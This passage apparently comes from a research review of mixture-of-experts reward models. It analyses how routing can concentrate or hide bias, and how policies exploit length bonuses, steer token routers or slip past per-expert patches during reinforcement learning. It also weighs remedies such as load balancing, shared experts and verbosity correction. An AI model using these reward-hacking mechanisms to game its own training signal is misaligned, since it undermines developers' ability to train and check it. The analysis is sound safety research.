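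Routing can amplify a bias by concentrating the biased expert's weight on a few prompts, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers contain a stock phrase. The biased expert usually scores these answers 0.1 points lower than the others, but one in 1,000 of them triggers a fault and scores 1 point higher, so the phrase still lowers the score on average. With β = 0.1 and full weight on this expert, the phrase appears in 71% of the optimal policy's answers. If the expert has a weight of 1/8 on every prompt, the share falls to 9.0%. If it has full weight on one prompt in eight and none elsewhere, its average weight is the same, but the overall share is 17.7%.

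The policy can reach this optimum only if it samples answers that trigger the fault during training. Fu and Xue sample 256 answers per iteration, so such an answer would initially appear about once in 39 iterations if the expert had full weight on every prompt, and less often if it was used on only some of them. A much rarer fault might never appear during training, although it would still affect the theoretical optimum.

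The length model also leaves out competition between length and quality. Because the two are independent, the optimal policy gains as much quality with the length bonus as without it. Competition does arise in best-of-N selection, where a developer draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues give the resulting change in a behaviour as

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

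where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so an answer can win through length at the expense of a better one.

Suppose quality is also a standard normal variable and adds 0.4 points per standard deviation on every prompt. The best of 16 answers, chosen for quality alone, is 1.77 standard deviations better than average. With full weight on the length-biased expert, the winner is 1.25 standard deviations better than average and 1.25 longer. With a weight of 1/8, it is 1.75 better and 0.22 longer. Averaged over the eight kinds of prompts, concentration adds less length than equal weights do (0.16 instead of 0.22) but loses more quality (0.065 instead of 0.014). Someone who monitored only average length would therefore favour the concentrated router, even though it loses more quality.

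### When the answer changes the route

All these examples assume a prompt-gated model, in which the policy can't change the weights. But in a multi-turn conversation, the prompt may include the policy's earlier answers, so a policy trained on whole conversations could influence the routing of later turns.

In a token-routed model, the policy can move towards an expert that gives higher scores even within a single answer. For example, suppose a router sends answers up to 2 standard deviations above the average length to expert A, which ignores length, and longer answers to expert B. Under the starting model, only 2.3% of answers reach expert B. The table shows the optimal policy for different versions of expert B, with β = 0.1 as before. The first row shows a prompt-only router that gives expert B a fixed weight of 2.3%.

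| Router and expert B | Expert B's average weight after training | Average length shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight; B adds 0.4 points per standard deviation of length | 2.3% | 0.09 |
| Threshold; B adds 0.4 points per standard deviation beyond the threshold | 50% | 2.0 |
| Threshold; B ignores length but scores every answer 0.8 points higher than A | 98.6% | 2.3 |
| Threshold; B adds 0.4 points per standard deviation of length | 99.97% | 4.1 |

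Before training, expert B has the same average weight in every row, so routing statistics collected on the starting model's answers would not show how the rows differ. The policy would also find the threshold easily, since about 6 of the first 256 sampled answers would already be beyond it.

In the third row, neither expert has a length bias. The bias comes from the router combined with a difference in the experts' overall score levels. A prompt-only router doesn't have this problem. If one expert scores every answer to a prompt 0.8 points higher, all the answers' totals rise by the same amount, and the optimal policy doesn't change. Preference pairs can correct the difference in level only if the two answers take different routes, because a constant cancels out when both go to the same expert. If few training pairs have answers on opposite sides of the threshold, the difference may survive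 training.

Fu and Xue's architecture limits this kind of steering by giving the shared expert a fixed weight of 0.75 in the standard set-up, so the answer can redirect only the remaining quarter of the weight in each converted layer. If the same limit applied to the scores in the last row of the table, with an unbiased shared expert, about 21% of answers would be beyond the threshold and the average shift would be 0.5 instead of 4.1. This is only an analogy, because the experts in a token-routed model change internal representations, and a small change in one layer can have a large effect on the final score.

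Routing by the answer can also reduce the effect of a bias. Suppose expert A gives the length bonus of 0.4, and expert B, which scores the longest answers, gives them all a score of 0. The optimal policy then stays almost entirely below the threshold, with an average shift of 1.6 instead of the 4 it would reach if expert A scored everything. Whether routing amplifies or reduces the bias depends on which expert scores the answers that the policy is moving towards.

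Comparing answers in pairs removes part of the policy's incentive to switch experts. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu's router takes both answers as input and selects one reward model to judge them. The policy learns only which answer won, so it gains no advantage from a reward model that gives generally higher scores. It could still benefit from writing answers that the router sends to a reward model with a length bias, because that model would favour the longer answer.

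### A small weight can hide a large error

An expert with a low routing weight can still decide the outcome if its scores are large, and the marginalized loss does little to prevent this. Suppose that two experts have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and that their margins for the correct answer are +1 and −12. The loss depends on the weighted average of their probabilities:

0.9 · σ(1) + 0.1 · σ(−12) = 0.66

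By this measure the mixture gets the pair right. The weighted average of the scores gives

0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−12) = −0.3

which means that the wrong answer receives the higher reward.

The second expert's error adds little to the training loss, which is 0.42 with that expert's margin at −12 and would be 0.31 if both experts had a margin of +1. Making the −12 margin even more negative adds practically nothing, because the expert's probability for the correct answer is already close to zero. The gradient on that margin is also tiny. It would be about 60,000 times as large under the conventional Bradley-Terry loss on the weighted score.

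A policy trained on the weighted score could exploit such an expert. If the expert adds 4 points per standard deviation of length and has a weight of 0.1, it contributes as much to the total as a fully weighted expert that adds 0.4 points. The average length shift is 4 in both cases. If the wrong answer in a pair is 3 standard deviations longer and the expert's scores are otherwise equal, the expert's margin is the −12 used above.

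The marginalized loss also does little to correct a length bonus this large. When the longer answer is right, the expert already predicts the label almost perfectly, so there is almost nothing to correct. When the shorter answer is right, the expert has almost no responsibility for the label, so it again receives almost no correction. Training wouldn't necessarily produce such an expert, because a moderate bonus would tend to shrink if length were unrelated to the labels.

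Only some designs have this mismatch. Wang, Mu and colleagues train on averaged probabilities but use averaged scores as the reward. Their diversity term doesn't limit extreme margins, because it penalizes correlation, which stays the same if all of an expert's scores become ten times larger. ArmoRM avoids the mismatch because its router learns from the same weighted score that the model later uses. Fu and Xue also apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the final score when they train the mixture.

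In MiCRo, Shen and colleagues also combine the experts' probabilities when making the final preference prediction, so an expert with a weight of 0.1 can change the predicted probability by at most 0.1, however extreme its scores are. But this prediction compares two answers, whereas PPO needs a score for a single answer. A developer using MiCRo's heads with PPO might average their scores, which would introduce the mismatch.

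Some experts perform poorly where their weights are low. In one of Wang, Mu and colleagues' five-expert models, six combinations of expert and category had an average weight below 5%. Accuracy in these six averaged 53%, compared with about 67% for the most heavily weighted expert in each category. The lowest accuracy was 46%, for an expert with a weight of 0.08% on fiction questions. With 240 test pairs, that is within the range expected from guessing.

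Shen and colleagues found much more consistent errors on the preference-reversal data, where one of ten heads ordered only 4% of the factual-accuracy pairs correctly. This head may not be faulty, because in these data a head that suits creativity may be wrong about almost every factual-accuracy pair. The head becomes a problem if its margins are large and it keeps some weight when responses should be judged on factual accuracy.

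Neither set of accuracy figures measures the size of the margins, so we don't know how much the mismatch matters in practice. Concentration helps when an expert's weight is very close to zero. At a weight of 0.0008, a margin of −12 subtracts only about 0.01 points from the total. The risk is greater at weights of around 5% or 10%, where an expert's error adds little to the marginalized loss but still affects the reward.

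### Routing during policy training

A brief literature search found no study that tracks a reward model's routing while a policy trains on it. Wang, Mu and colleagues came close when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy for 1,000 steps on rewards from their mixture. They report how often a language-model judge preferred the resulting answers, but not how the experts' contributions or the length of the answers changed. Routing weights alone wouldn't have revealed exploitation, because a prompt-gated model gives each prompt the same weights throughout policy training. Detecting exploitation in such a model requires tracking each expert's weighted score.

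Wu and Lu's router, by contrast, does change during policy training. An earlier system, LASER, picks one reward model for each batch of prompts and updates its choice using feedback from training. Wu and Lu argue that LASER can settle on a poor reward model too early because it doesn't explore the alternatives enough. Their router starts from what it has learned on existing preference data. It then draws a random estimate of each reward model's usefulness from a probability distribution and picks the model with the highest estimate, so models whose usefulness is uncertain can still be chosen. The problem this addresses is similar to load collapse, but it is caused by too little exploration rather than by a policy that steers the router.

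Some studies examine routing during reinforcement learning when the policy itself is a mixture of experts. *PR2* (2026) defines router drift as a change in the experts selected for the same text between an older copy of the policy and the current one. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) measures how much the routing scores change for the experts that the older copy used, and adjusts the size of the policy's updates accordingly. Both papers address unstable training of the policy, whereas the reward model in Fu and Xue's argument stays fixed.

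To test whether a policy is steering the router of a fixed token-routed reward model, one could compare the policy's answers to the same prompts at different stages of training. If it is, later answers should activate different experts and receive higher proxy rewards as a result. A change in routing alone wouldn't prove exploitation, since better answers might also need different experts.

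## What happened when mixture-of-experts reward models were used to train policies?

Fu and Xue's experiments come closest to testing their claim. Their method, UMM-RM, led to better policies than a conventional reward model. But UMM-RM merges its experts and removes the router before policy training begins, so this result is weak evidence about routing. A better test is to compare UMM-RM with the unmerged model, which keeps its router. Two versions of the paper report conflicting results for that comparison.

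### Building a mixture and merging it again

UMM-RM is short for "upcycle-and-merge mixture-of-experts reward model". Upcycling means building a mixture from copies of a trained network instead of training one from scratch. In Fu and Xue's model, one shared and seven routed experts replace each feed-forward block. If h is the internal representation of a token, the new layer computes

0.75 · F_shared(h) + 0.25 · [v₁ F₁(h) + … + v_m F_m(h)]

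Each F is one copy of the block. The sum covers the m routed experts that the router picks for this token (two, four or six, depending on the experiment), and their weights v add up to 1.

Fu and Xue then train the model on preference pairs. The shared expert processes every token and is meant to learn what people prefer regardless of the instruction. The routed experts are meant to learn preferences specific to certain instructions or tasks.

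The last step merges the eight copies into one block:

θ_merged = a₀ θ_shared + a₁ θ₁ + … + a₇ θ₇

Here θ stands for a block's parameters. The weights a₀ to a₇ are learned and, unlike the router's weights, are the same for every input. The merged model is about as large as the original language model and needs about as much compute to run.

Averaging experts' parameters can give a different result from averaging their outputs. Suppose one expert multiplies a feature by +1, another multiplies it by −1, and both then replace negative results with zero. The average of their outputs is positive whenever the feature is nonzero. But averaging their parameters cancels the +1 and −1, so the merged block's output doesn't depend on the feature. Experts that start as copies and train briefly may stay similar enough to avoid this. Merging removes the router and can also remove some of what the experts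 learned, so any difference between the merged and unmerged models has at least two possible causes.

The recipe has a precedent in XFT, which Ding and colleagues developed to teach language models to write code. According to Fu and Xue, Ding and colleagues found that upcycling alone helped little in instruction tuning. XFT adds a shared expert and adjusts the routing weights during training, then merges the experts. In both methods the mixture exists only during training, so any lasting benefit must come from how it changes what the network learns.

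### Results against a dense reward model

The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, uses base models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework for research on learning from human feedback. Fu and Xue trained policies for 3,000 PPO steps and tracked their gold rewards. They compared UMM-RM with a dense reward model, ensembles of reward models, and a model made by averaging the parameters of separately trained reward models. The policy trained on UMM-RM with six active experts won 36.4% of its comparisons with the policy trained on the dense model, lost 21.3%, and tied 42.3%. Excluding ties, it won 63% of the comparisons.

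Fu and Xue also found less reward hacking when more routed experts were active during training. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that with more active experts, the proxy and gold rewards stayed closer together and the policy had a lower KL divergence from its starting point. Policies tended to write meaningless answers once the divergence exceeded 150, which often happened with the smallest base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

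We would expect this pattern if relying on fewer experts makes a reward easier to exploit. But the merged models had no router during policy training, so the number of active experts could affect the policy only by changing what the reward model had learned. With six active experts, the routed experts learn from nearly the same tokens and probably stay more alike, so merging them loses less. That would explain the result even if no expert had learned a bias.

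The lower divergence is another complication, because a policy that moves less has fewer opportunities to exploit its reward, and a policy moves less if the reward model's scores vary less. Ruling this out would require comparing gold rewards at the same divergence instead of after the same number of steps.

The dense model is also a surprisingly weak baseline, and its accuracy changed between versions. The table shows accuracies for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The section on overfitting discusses the later figures.

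| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, harmlessness | 54.2% | 51.2% |
| Dense, helpfulness | 53.4% | 44.6% |
| Dense, WebGPT | 58.2% | 52.2% |
| Unmerged, two active experts, harmlessness | 56.8% | 59.8% |
| Unmerged, two active experts, helpfulness | 53.9% | 53.8% |
| Unmerged, two active experts, WebGPT | 58.1% | 57.0% |

The mixture's average lead over the dense model grew from 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points, mostly because the dense model lost 5.9 points on average. The mixture gained only 0.6 points.

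Some of the dense models do worse than guessing. One dense baseline scored 38.6%, which would be about five standard errors below 50% on a test set of 500 pairs, like the Anthropic ones, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The dense TinyLlama model scored 44.6% on helpfulness, so reversing all its predictions would give 55.4%, which is better than the mixture with two active experts. A reward model could tend to score the wrong answer higher because of unsuitable training settings, an error in preparing the data, or a real difference between the training and test pairs. Whatever the reason, a reward model doesn't have to be very good to beat such a baseline.

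The ensembles are a stronger comparison. In the earlier version, each ensemble combined four TinyLlama reward models, and all three were slightly more accurate than the merged model with six active experts (59.0% to 59.4% on average, compared with 58.7%). Yet the merged models with four and six active experts did better than the ensembles in PPO. The most accurate ensemble, which lowers the reward when its members disagree, did worst of the three. Accuracy on existing pairs was therefore a poor predictor of how reliable a reward would remain when a policy trained on it.

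That version also includes best-of-N tests with up to 128 answers per prompt. Win rates rose quickly up to about 16 answers and then levelled off, and reward models with more active experts reached higher final win rates. These tests involve much milder optimization than the PPO runs. Choosing the best of 128 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.9 by the usual formula, log N − (N − 1)/N. The two algorithms' divergences aren't strictly comparable, but a policy with a divergence of 150 has clearly moved much further.

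### With and without the router

If the router causes reward hacking, the unmerged model should be easier to exploit than the merged one. In the second version of the paper, Fu and Xue wrote that the merged models with four and six active experts consistently did better than the unmerged ones. But the results in the October version suggest that removing the router made reward hacking worse. With six active experts, the gold reward generally rose when the policy trained on the unmerged model, but it peaked and then fell when the policy trained on the merged model.

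Fu and Xue changed both the gold model and the KL coefficient between these versions, and either change could have affected the result. A weaker KL penalty lets the policy move further in the same number of steps, so it may pass the point where the gold reward peaks. Suppose, for illustration, that the gold reward depends on the square root of the KL divergence, d, in the same way for both models:

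gold reward = 2d − 0.2d²

This curve peaks at d = 5, with a gold reward of 5. If the policy trained on the unmerged model ends at d = 4, its gold reward rises throughout training, to 4.8. If the policy trained on the merged model ends at d = 8, its gold reward peaks and then falls to 3.2. The two reward models are equally good at every distance. The merged model looks worse only because its policy moved further, perhaps as a result of its scores varying more.

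Accuracy gives no reason to expect a large difference in either direction. The earlier version compares TinyLlama's merged and unmerged models on three data sets, with two, four and six active experts. Across these nine comparisons, the merged model was 0.1 points more accurate on average. The differences ranged from 0.6 points in favour of the unmerged model to 1.5 points in favour of the merged one.

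Using six active experts also makes this a weak test of routing, because the router can exclude only one of the seven routed experts per token. It can still give the six very different weights, but together they receive only a quarter of the total weight. Concentration could do more harm in an unmerged model with two active experts and less weight on the shared expert.

Fu and Xue's experiment varying the shared weight fits their claim better. With a shared weight of 0.1, the proxy reward rose while the gold reward fell. This setting gives the routed experts 90% of the weight in each layer instead of 25%, so a biased expert could have far more influence.

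However, lowering the shared weight also changes how the shared expert learns. Its gradient is proportional to its weight, so going from 0.75 to 0.1 makes the gradient 7.5 times smaller. An optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales its updates, would undo much of this, but the output would still depend less on the shared expert, which learns from all tokens, and more on the routed experts, which each learn from only some. The gold reward could then fall because the experts have overfitted, even if the router spreads its weight evenly.

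Raising the shared weight doesn't always reduce reward hacking either. At a shared weight of 1, the routed experts contribute nothing and the model is equivalent to a dense reward model, which Fu and Xue found did worse than UMM-RM. Some contribution from the routed experts therefore seems to help, at least during training, provided that the dense baseline was trained properly.

Fu and Xue don't report routing loads, answer lengths or separate scores for the experts. So the fall in gold reward at a shared weight of 0.1 can't be traced to a particular expert, and it isn't known whether routing was more concentrated at low shared weights or whether the policy's answers grew longer or more repetitive.

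### A gold model trained on the same pairs

The gold model in the October version is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Fu and Xue trained on the same preference data as the reward models under test. A larger model may learn the data better, but it can also learn the same biases. If people in the training data tended to choose longer answers, the gold model and the reward models could all learn to reward length.

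In the length example from the previous section, suppose the proxy gives 0.4 points per standard deviation of length and the gold model gives 0.3, although length has nothing to do with quality. With β = 0.1, the policy's answers become 4 standard deviations longer. The proxy reward rises by 1.6 points and the gold reward by 1.2, so the curves look like an improvement even though the answers are no better.

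A shared bias can also reverse a comparison between reward models. A policy trained on a reward that ignores length wouldn't gain those 1.2 points, so its gold reward would look lower. The unmerged model's gold reward could be rising because it resists exploitation better than the merged model, or because it has learned the same biases as the gold model. The second version's results have a similar weakness if its gold model shared biases with the reward models, so there's no strong reason to prefer either set of curves.

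Human judges could separate these explanations by comparing answers from the two policies, ideally with length held constant. A gold model trained on different data would be a cheaper improvement, but it might still have some of the same biases if people with similar habits labeled its data.

### DMoERM's policy tests without a router

*DMoERM* describes an earlier mixture with separate experts for different tasks. Quan started from the problem that training one reward model on several tasks can make it worse at each, which is the opposite of the problem in Fu and Xue's claim. A model trained only on roleplay data ordered 56.7% of the roleplay test pairs correctly. Adding data for casual conversation and text creation lowered this to 52.0%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, even though the specialized models learned from fewer pairs.

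DMoERM therefore splits the data by task at its outer level. A small classifier assigns each input to text creation, roleplay, objective questions, subjective questions or casual conversation, and only the reward model for that category scores the answer. Quan trained this router on category labels and then froze it. For each input, one expert receives all the weight, but the loop described earlier can't occur because the router doesn't learn from the preference loss.

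Each of the five reward models is itself a dense mixture, meaning all its experts are active for every input. The roleplay model has six experts, for qualities such as empathy and conversational sense. Each expert is a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to a shared model. Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, labeled the data for these qualities by judging every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. Quan kept only the pairs on which both judgments agreed. A small network then learned to combine the experts' internal outputs into one score.

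The shared roleplay model, which was the expert for a single task, overfit in the first phase of training. It trained on about 2,500 examples, 60% of the 4,150 annotated. Its accuracy on the training pairs rose quickly, but its accuracy on new pairs settled at 56%. Quan then added the six experts and trained the network that combines them on the remaining examples, which raised accuracy on new pairs to 68%.

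The next table shows accuracy on all tasks for three sizes of base model. The ensembles average the scores of several reward models, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement.

| | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 58.2% | 59.2% | 60.5% |
| Best of three ensembles | 62.6% | 63.6% | 65.1% |
| DMoERM without the outer router | 67.0% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
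| DMoERM | 70.7% | 72.1% | 73.2% |
| Without the outer router, same number of annotations | 64.1% | 65.3% | 66.5% |

The full model was 3.6 to 3.7 points more accurate than the version without the outer router, but it also has five separate base models and a different list of qualities for each task, so the gap may not be due to routing alone. The last row shows how much the additional labels contributed. When Quan trained the version without the router on a sixth of the data, to match the other methods' number of annotations, its lead over the best ensemble shrank from 4.4–4.8 points to 1.4–1.7.

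Quan used only roleplay prompts for the main tests of over-optimization. The outer router would have sent all of these to the same reward model, so he tested that model on its own. He compared methods at equal KL divergence, which avoids the problem with comparing policies after the same number of steps. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, while the reward models and the policy had 1.8 billion.

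In the best-of-N test, Quan drew up to 60,000 answers for each prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10. Beyond about 8,000 answers, the gold reward showed signs of over-optimization for the ensembles but stayed stable for DMoERM's roleplay model. In the PPO test, which ran for 3,000 steps with three random seeds, DMoERM again had a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence.

The gold model had been fine-tuned on the same task data, so it could share biases with the reward models, as in Fu and Xue's experiment. But Quan also had people compare the answers, using 100 prompts at each of three stages of optimization. DMoERM's win rate against the ensembles rose at each stage, to about 87% for best-of-N and 68% for PPO, so its advantage is less likely to exist only in the gold model's scores.

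In one example, a user asked for a brief description of the aroma of dim sum drifting out of a box. After PPO with a single reward model, the policy wrote just over 100 words in the English translation and compared the aroma to a shy maiden. After PPO with DMoERM, the policy wrote about 40 words. Quan describes long and repetitive answers as a sign of over-optimization in the other methods. The paper doesn't report average answer lengths, though, so this example may not be typical.

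A further experiment tested 7-billion-parameter models on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark that differs from the reward model's training data. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers. The win rate of the policy trained with DMoERM rose during training, whether it trained on benchmark prompts or on prompts like those in the reward model's data. But this test used the version without the outer router, so none of the policy experiments in *DMoERM* shows what happens when a router chooses between experts while a policy trains.

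Later mixtures, including ArmoRM, MiCRo and UMM-RM, moved towards routers that learn from preferences. These designs reduce the compute needed to train many separate models. In DMoERM, training one inner mixture took about 80 hours of GPU time, eight times as much as a single reward model. However, a learned router may select the wrong experts, a risk that DMoERM's fixed categories largely avoid.

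### Several heads without a router

UMM-RM's results may have little to do with routing if a reward model can become more robust by training several heads and using only one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such a model in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. One head learns from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a second predicts ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. The heads share the same underlying network, and there's no router.

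They built the reward models on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained a policy of the same size with PPO. They took the prompts from a different collection than the reward models' training data, since a policy can more easily find a reward model's weaknesses on unfamiliar prompts. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on the collection the prompts came from, so the gold and proxy models were less likely to share biases than those in Fu and Xue's experiment.

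The jointly trained model had higher gold rewards than all the baselines in both PPO and best-of-N tests. It did about equally well with the preference head alone as with the average of both heads' scores, so most of the benefit seems to come from the joint training. Predicting several qualities changes the shared network's features, and the preference head can use these features even when the other head is switched off.

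Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why one head is enough, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Under the theorem, a high score from the preference head guarantees a minimum average score from the other head, up to an error ε. The theorem assumes that the network's features are bounded, so both heads' scores are bounded too, and a large enough ε makes such a guarantee true automatically.

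A similar explanation could apply to UMM-RM. Training with eight copies of each block may produce better parameters, and merging may keep much of that improvement. A dense model could then do worse even if a router never causes reward hacking.

The experiment also shows a risk of combining experts without choosing between them. One baseline trained the preference and quality models separately and combined their scores. It did better than two established methods against reward hacking but worse than the preference model alone in the best-of-N test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the quality model, which had less training data and judged answers poorly. A good router would have given the quality model less weight.

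The baselines also show that results under one kind of optimization don't reliably predict results under another. With ODIN, which trains separate scores for quality and length, the gold reward rose slightly in the best-of-N test but fell in PPO. With GRM, which adds a text-generation objective to reward training, it rose in PPO but fell in the best-of-N test. Fu and Xue's favourable best-of-N results therefore don't show how the same reward models would behave in longer PPO runs.

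### Routers that stay active

There is little evidence on policies trained with an active router. In *PrefMoE*'s robot-control experiments, policies did better when the reward model had four experts rather than one, which is evidence against the idea that routing generally makes rewards worse. Performance on these simulated tasks can be measured without a gold model. But the policies learned from recorded behaviour and couldn't try new actions during training, so they had fewer chances to find a flaw in the reward.

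In *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) train simulated robots that can try new actions. Their reward model, MoE-GUIDE, learns from demonstrations instead of preference pairs. Its experts compress a description of the robot's state and then reconstruct it. A good reconstruction suggests that the state resembles the demonstrations, so the model assigns that state a high reward, which is added to the ordinary task reward.

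In earlier experiments, MoE-GUIDE also gave high rewards to states unlike those in the demonstrations. Malomgré and Simoens describe how a policy could exploit this. If a reward model trained on demonstrations of walking also rewards an unusual stationary pose, a robot may learn to hold the pose and never walk. This resembles the last step in Fu and Xue's claim, but the router isn't necessarily the cause, since a single network can also reconstruct unfamiliar states well.

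Local corrections, called patches, address the problem while leaving the trained experts unchanged. A search looks for high-reward states, and a separate check flags those outside the range of the demonstrations. Each patch belongs to one expert and lowers the reward for states that this expert represents similarly. The size of the reduction also depends on the expert's routing weight. A candidate patch is rejected or narrowed if it lowers the reward for demonstrations that should keep theirs.

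A policy might be able to avoid a patch by changing the route, because each patch depends on a routing weight. Suppose a state has a reward of 0.8, and a patch at full strength subtracts the expert's routing weight. At a weight of 0.9, the reward drops to 0, the lowest value allowed. If the policy finds another state that the same expert represents identically but with a routing weight of 0.2, the reward drops only to 0.6, unless another expert has a patch there. Checking the patched reward only at the original state would not reveal this.

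Another way to keep a router active is to have it choose between complete reward models. LASER picks one for each batch of prompts and trains the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without PPO. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* points out that prompts in the same batch may need different reward models, so even a good choice for the batch can be wrong for some of them. Any resulting bias would come from routing whole batches, not from an expert trained on too little data.

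Developers now often train large language models with generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of producing only a number. If the reward model is a mixture of experts, its routers are active throughout policy training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, describes generative reward models that favoured long answers. The model's developers tried more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the architecture, but the bias often still appeared during reinforcement learning. They therefore checked whether the policy's answers were getting longer and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy began to exploit the bias.

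This is a stronger example of a policy exploiting length than anything in Fu and Xue's experiments, but it doesn't show that routing caused the problem, because the developers don't compare their reward model with a dense one or trace the bias to particular experts. Their experience suggests that testing experts before policy training may miss a bias that matters later.

Growing length isn't always a sign of reward hacking either. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of Nvidia's language models, says that responses quickly grew longer during training with a generative reward model. Most of the growth was in the model's reasoning before its final answer, and the reward model judged only the final answer. The developers added a bonus for responses that were shorter than others to the same prompt, but only if they scored highly, so that the model wouldn't learn to give short but poor answers.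 Verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy. To test Fu and Xue's claim, researchers would have to measure the length of the final answer separately, because a reward model can't directly reward text it never receives.

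## Which remedies address which step, and how can one check that they worked?

Each remedy acts on one of the four links in Fu and Xue's claim and can leave the others in place. Dropout and shared experts, covered in earlier sections, act on overfitting. Load balancing stops a few experts from taking over the whole data set, but a biased expert can still decide the scores for one kind of prompt. Length corrections can remove a bias on average but leave it in the inputs that a router concentrates in one expert. Ensembles cancel errors that differ between their members but keep shared errors. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, add that suppressing one bias can strengthen another, and that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out.

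### Balancing the load

Developers usually treat load collapse by adding a term to the training loss. A common version, multiplied by a small coefficient such as 0.01, is

K · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_K P_K)

Here f_k is the share of a batch that the router sends to expert k, and P_k is that expert's average routing weight over the batch. If a router sends 70% of a batch to the first of four experts and 10% to each of the others, with average weights of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the term is 4 × (0.7 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.15) = 1.72. Perfect balance gives 1, and sending everything to one expert with full weight gives 4.

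The shares f_k are computed from counts, so they have no gradient, and the term affects the router only through the weights. For each input, it lowers the logits of experts whose load is above the average load, weighted by the router's weights for that input, and raises the others. If all the loads are equal, the gradient is zero for every input. A router can therefore send every advice prompt to one length-biased expert without any correction from this term, as long as every expert has the same total load.

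In models that select only a few experts per token, another way to balance load without an extra loss is to add an adjustable bias to each expert's logit when the router picks the top experts. After each batch, developers lower the bias of overloaded experts and raise that of underloaded ones. The weights on the selected experts' outputs still come from the original logits. Suppose an overloaded expert has a logit of 1.2 for a token and an underloaded one has a logit of 1.0. If both biases start at zero and move by 0.05 per batch, the adjusted values after three batches are 1.05 and 1.15, so the token goes to the second expert. This method avoids a conflict between the balancing gradient and the preference loss, but it also responds only to total load. It has no effect in a prompt-gated model with soft weights, because every expert scores every answer.

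Entropy terms can target either the average weights or each prompt's weights. The next table shows both measures for the three invented routers from the first section. In the balancing term, average weights replace the shares f_k because those routers use soft weights.

| | Load collapse | Local concentration | Expert duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing term | 3.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normalized entropy of the average weights | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
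| Average normalized entropy per prompt | 0.12 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Difference between the two entropies | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

A batch-level entropy term rewards a high value in the second row, so it addresses load collapse but not the other two conditions. The last row shows mutual information, which measures how much the prompt determines the choice of expert. It distinguishes local concentration from the other two conditions, but its value is the same whether the chosen expert is the best one for those prompts or a biased one.

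The effect of a batch-level balancing term also depends on the batch's contents. If a batch contains only maths prompts and the router sends them all to a good maths expert, the term penalizes this as it would load collapse and spreads the prompts across the other experts. With small or uniform batches, balancing therefore reduces local concentration whether it comes from useful specialization or harmful reliance on one expert. The router may also rarely use an expert because that expert is weak. Balancing gives the weak expert more training data, which may improve it, but until then it also gives that expert more influence over the score.

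One could also address the slow recovery of neglected experts by changing the update rule. Xu and colleagues show that under entropic mirror descent, recovery time grows only logarithmically as the starting weight shrinks. In the earlier two-expert example, recovery from a weight of 0.001 to 0.5 would take about 7 units of time instead of 506. The rule multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the expert's advantage, so a small weight no longer slows the logit's response. But the same rule lets an expert with a small early advantage take over faster.

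### ArmoRM's verbosity correction

ArmoRM addresses surface features more directly. Each head predicts a named quality, and the answer can't change the routing weights, so a developer can calculate how many points of a score come from each head, such as helpfulness or correctness.

The verbosity correction described earlier, which removes each head's overall correlation with verbosity, replaces the head's score r_k with

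r_k − λ_k · r_verbosity

Wang, Xiong and colleagues calculated each λ_k on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers. With an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λ_k would be the correlation times the standard deviation of the score being corrected, divided by that of verbosity. For example, if helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of 0.7, and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.7 respectively, λ is 0.5. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a verbosity of 0.9 then gets an adjusted score of 0.35 (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.9). A shorter answer with a helpfulness of 0.7 and a verbosity of 0.4 gets 0.50 and now ranks higher.

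The final score becomes

Σ w_k r_k − (Σ w_k λ_k) · r_verbosity

so the router also sets the strength of the length penalty. Suppose that two heads have λ values of 0.5 and 0.1. If a prompt gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty coefficient is 0.46. If the weights are the other way round, it is 0.14.

A correction calculated over all prompts can leave bias on particular kinds of prompt, which matters when the router treats those kinds differently. Suppose the reference data contain equal numbers of maths and advice prompts, with the same average scores and the same spread of verbosity. A head gives 0.2 points per unit of verbosity on maths and 0.8 on advice. Subtracting the average of 0.5 removes the overall correlation but leaves a penalty of 0.3 per unit on maths and a bonus of 0.3 on advice. If the router gives this head full weight on advice, the policy still gets the full 0.3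 bonus there.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled answer pairs, while the conventional reward model whose language model it reuses scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from hard chat questions (76.8% compared with 65.1%) and reasoning (97.3% compared with 86.4%), while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. The two models differ in their heads, training data, router and correction, so the comparison doesn't show what the correction contributed. A RewardBench score is also weak evidence of how good a policy the reward model will produce. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy under PPO.

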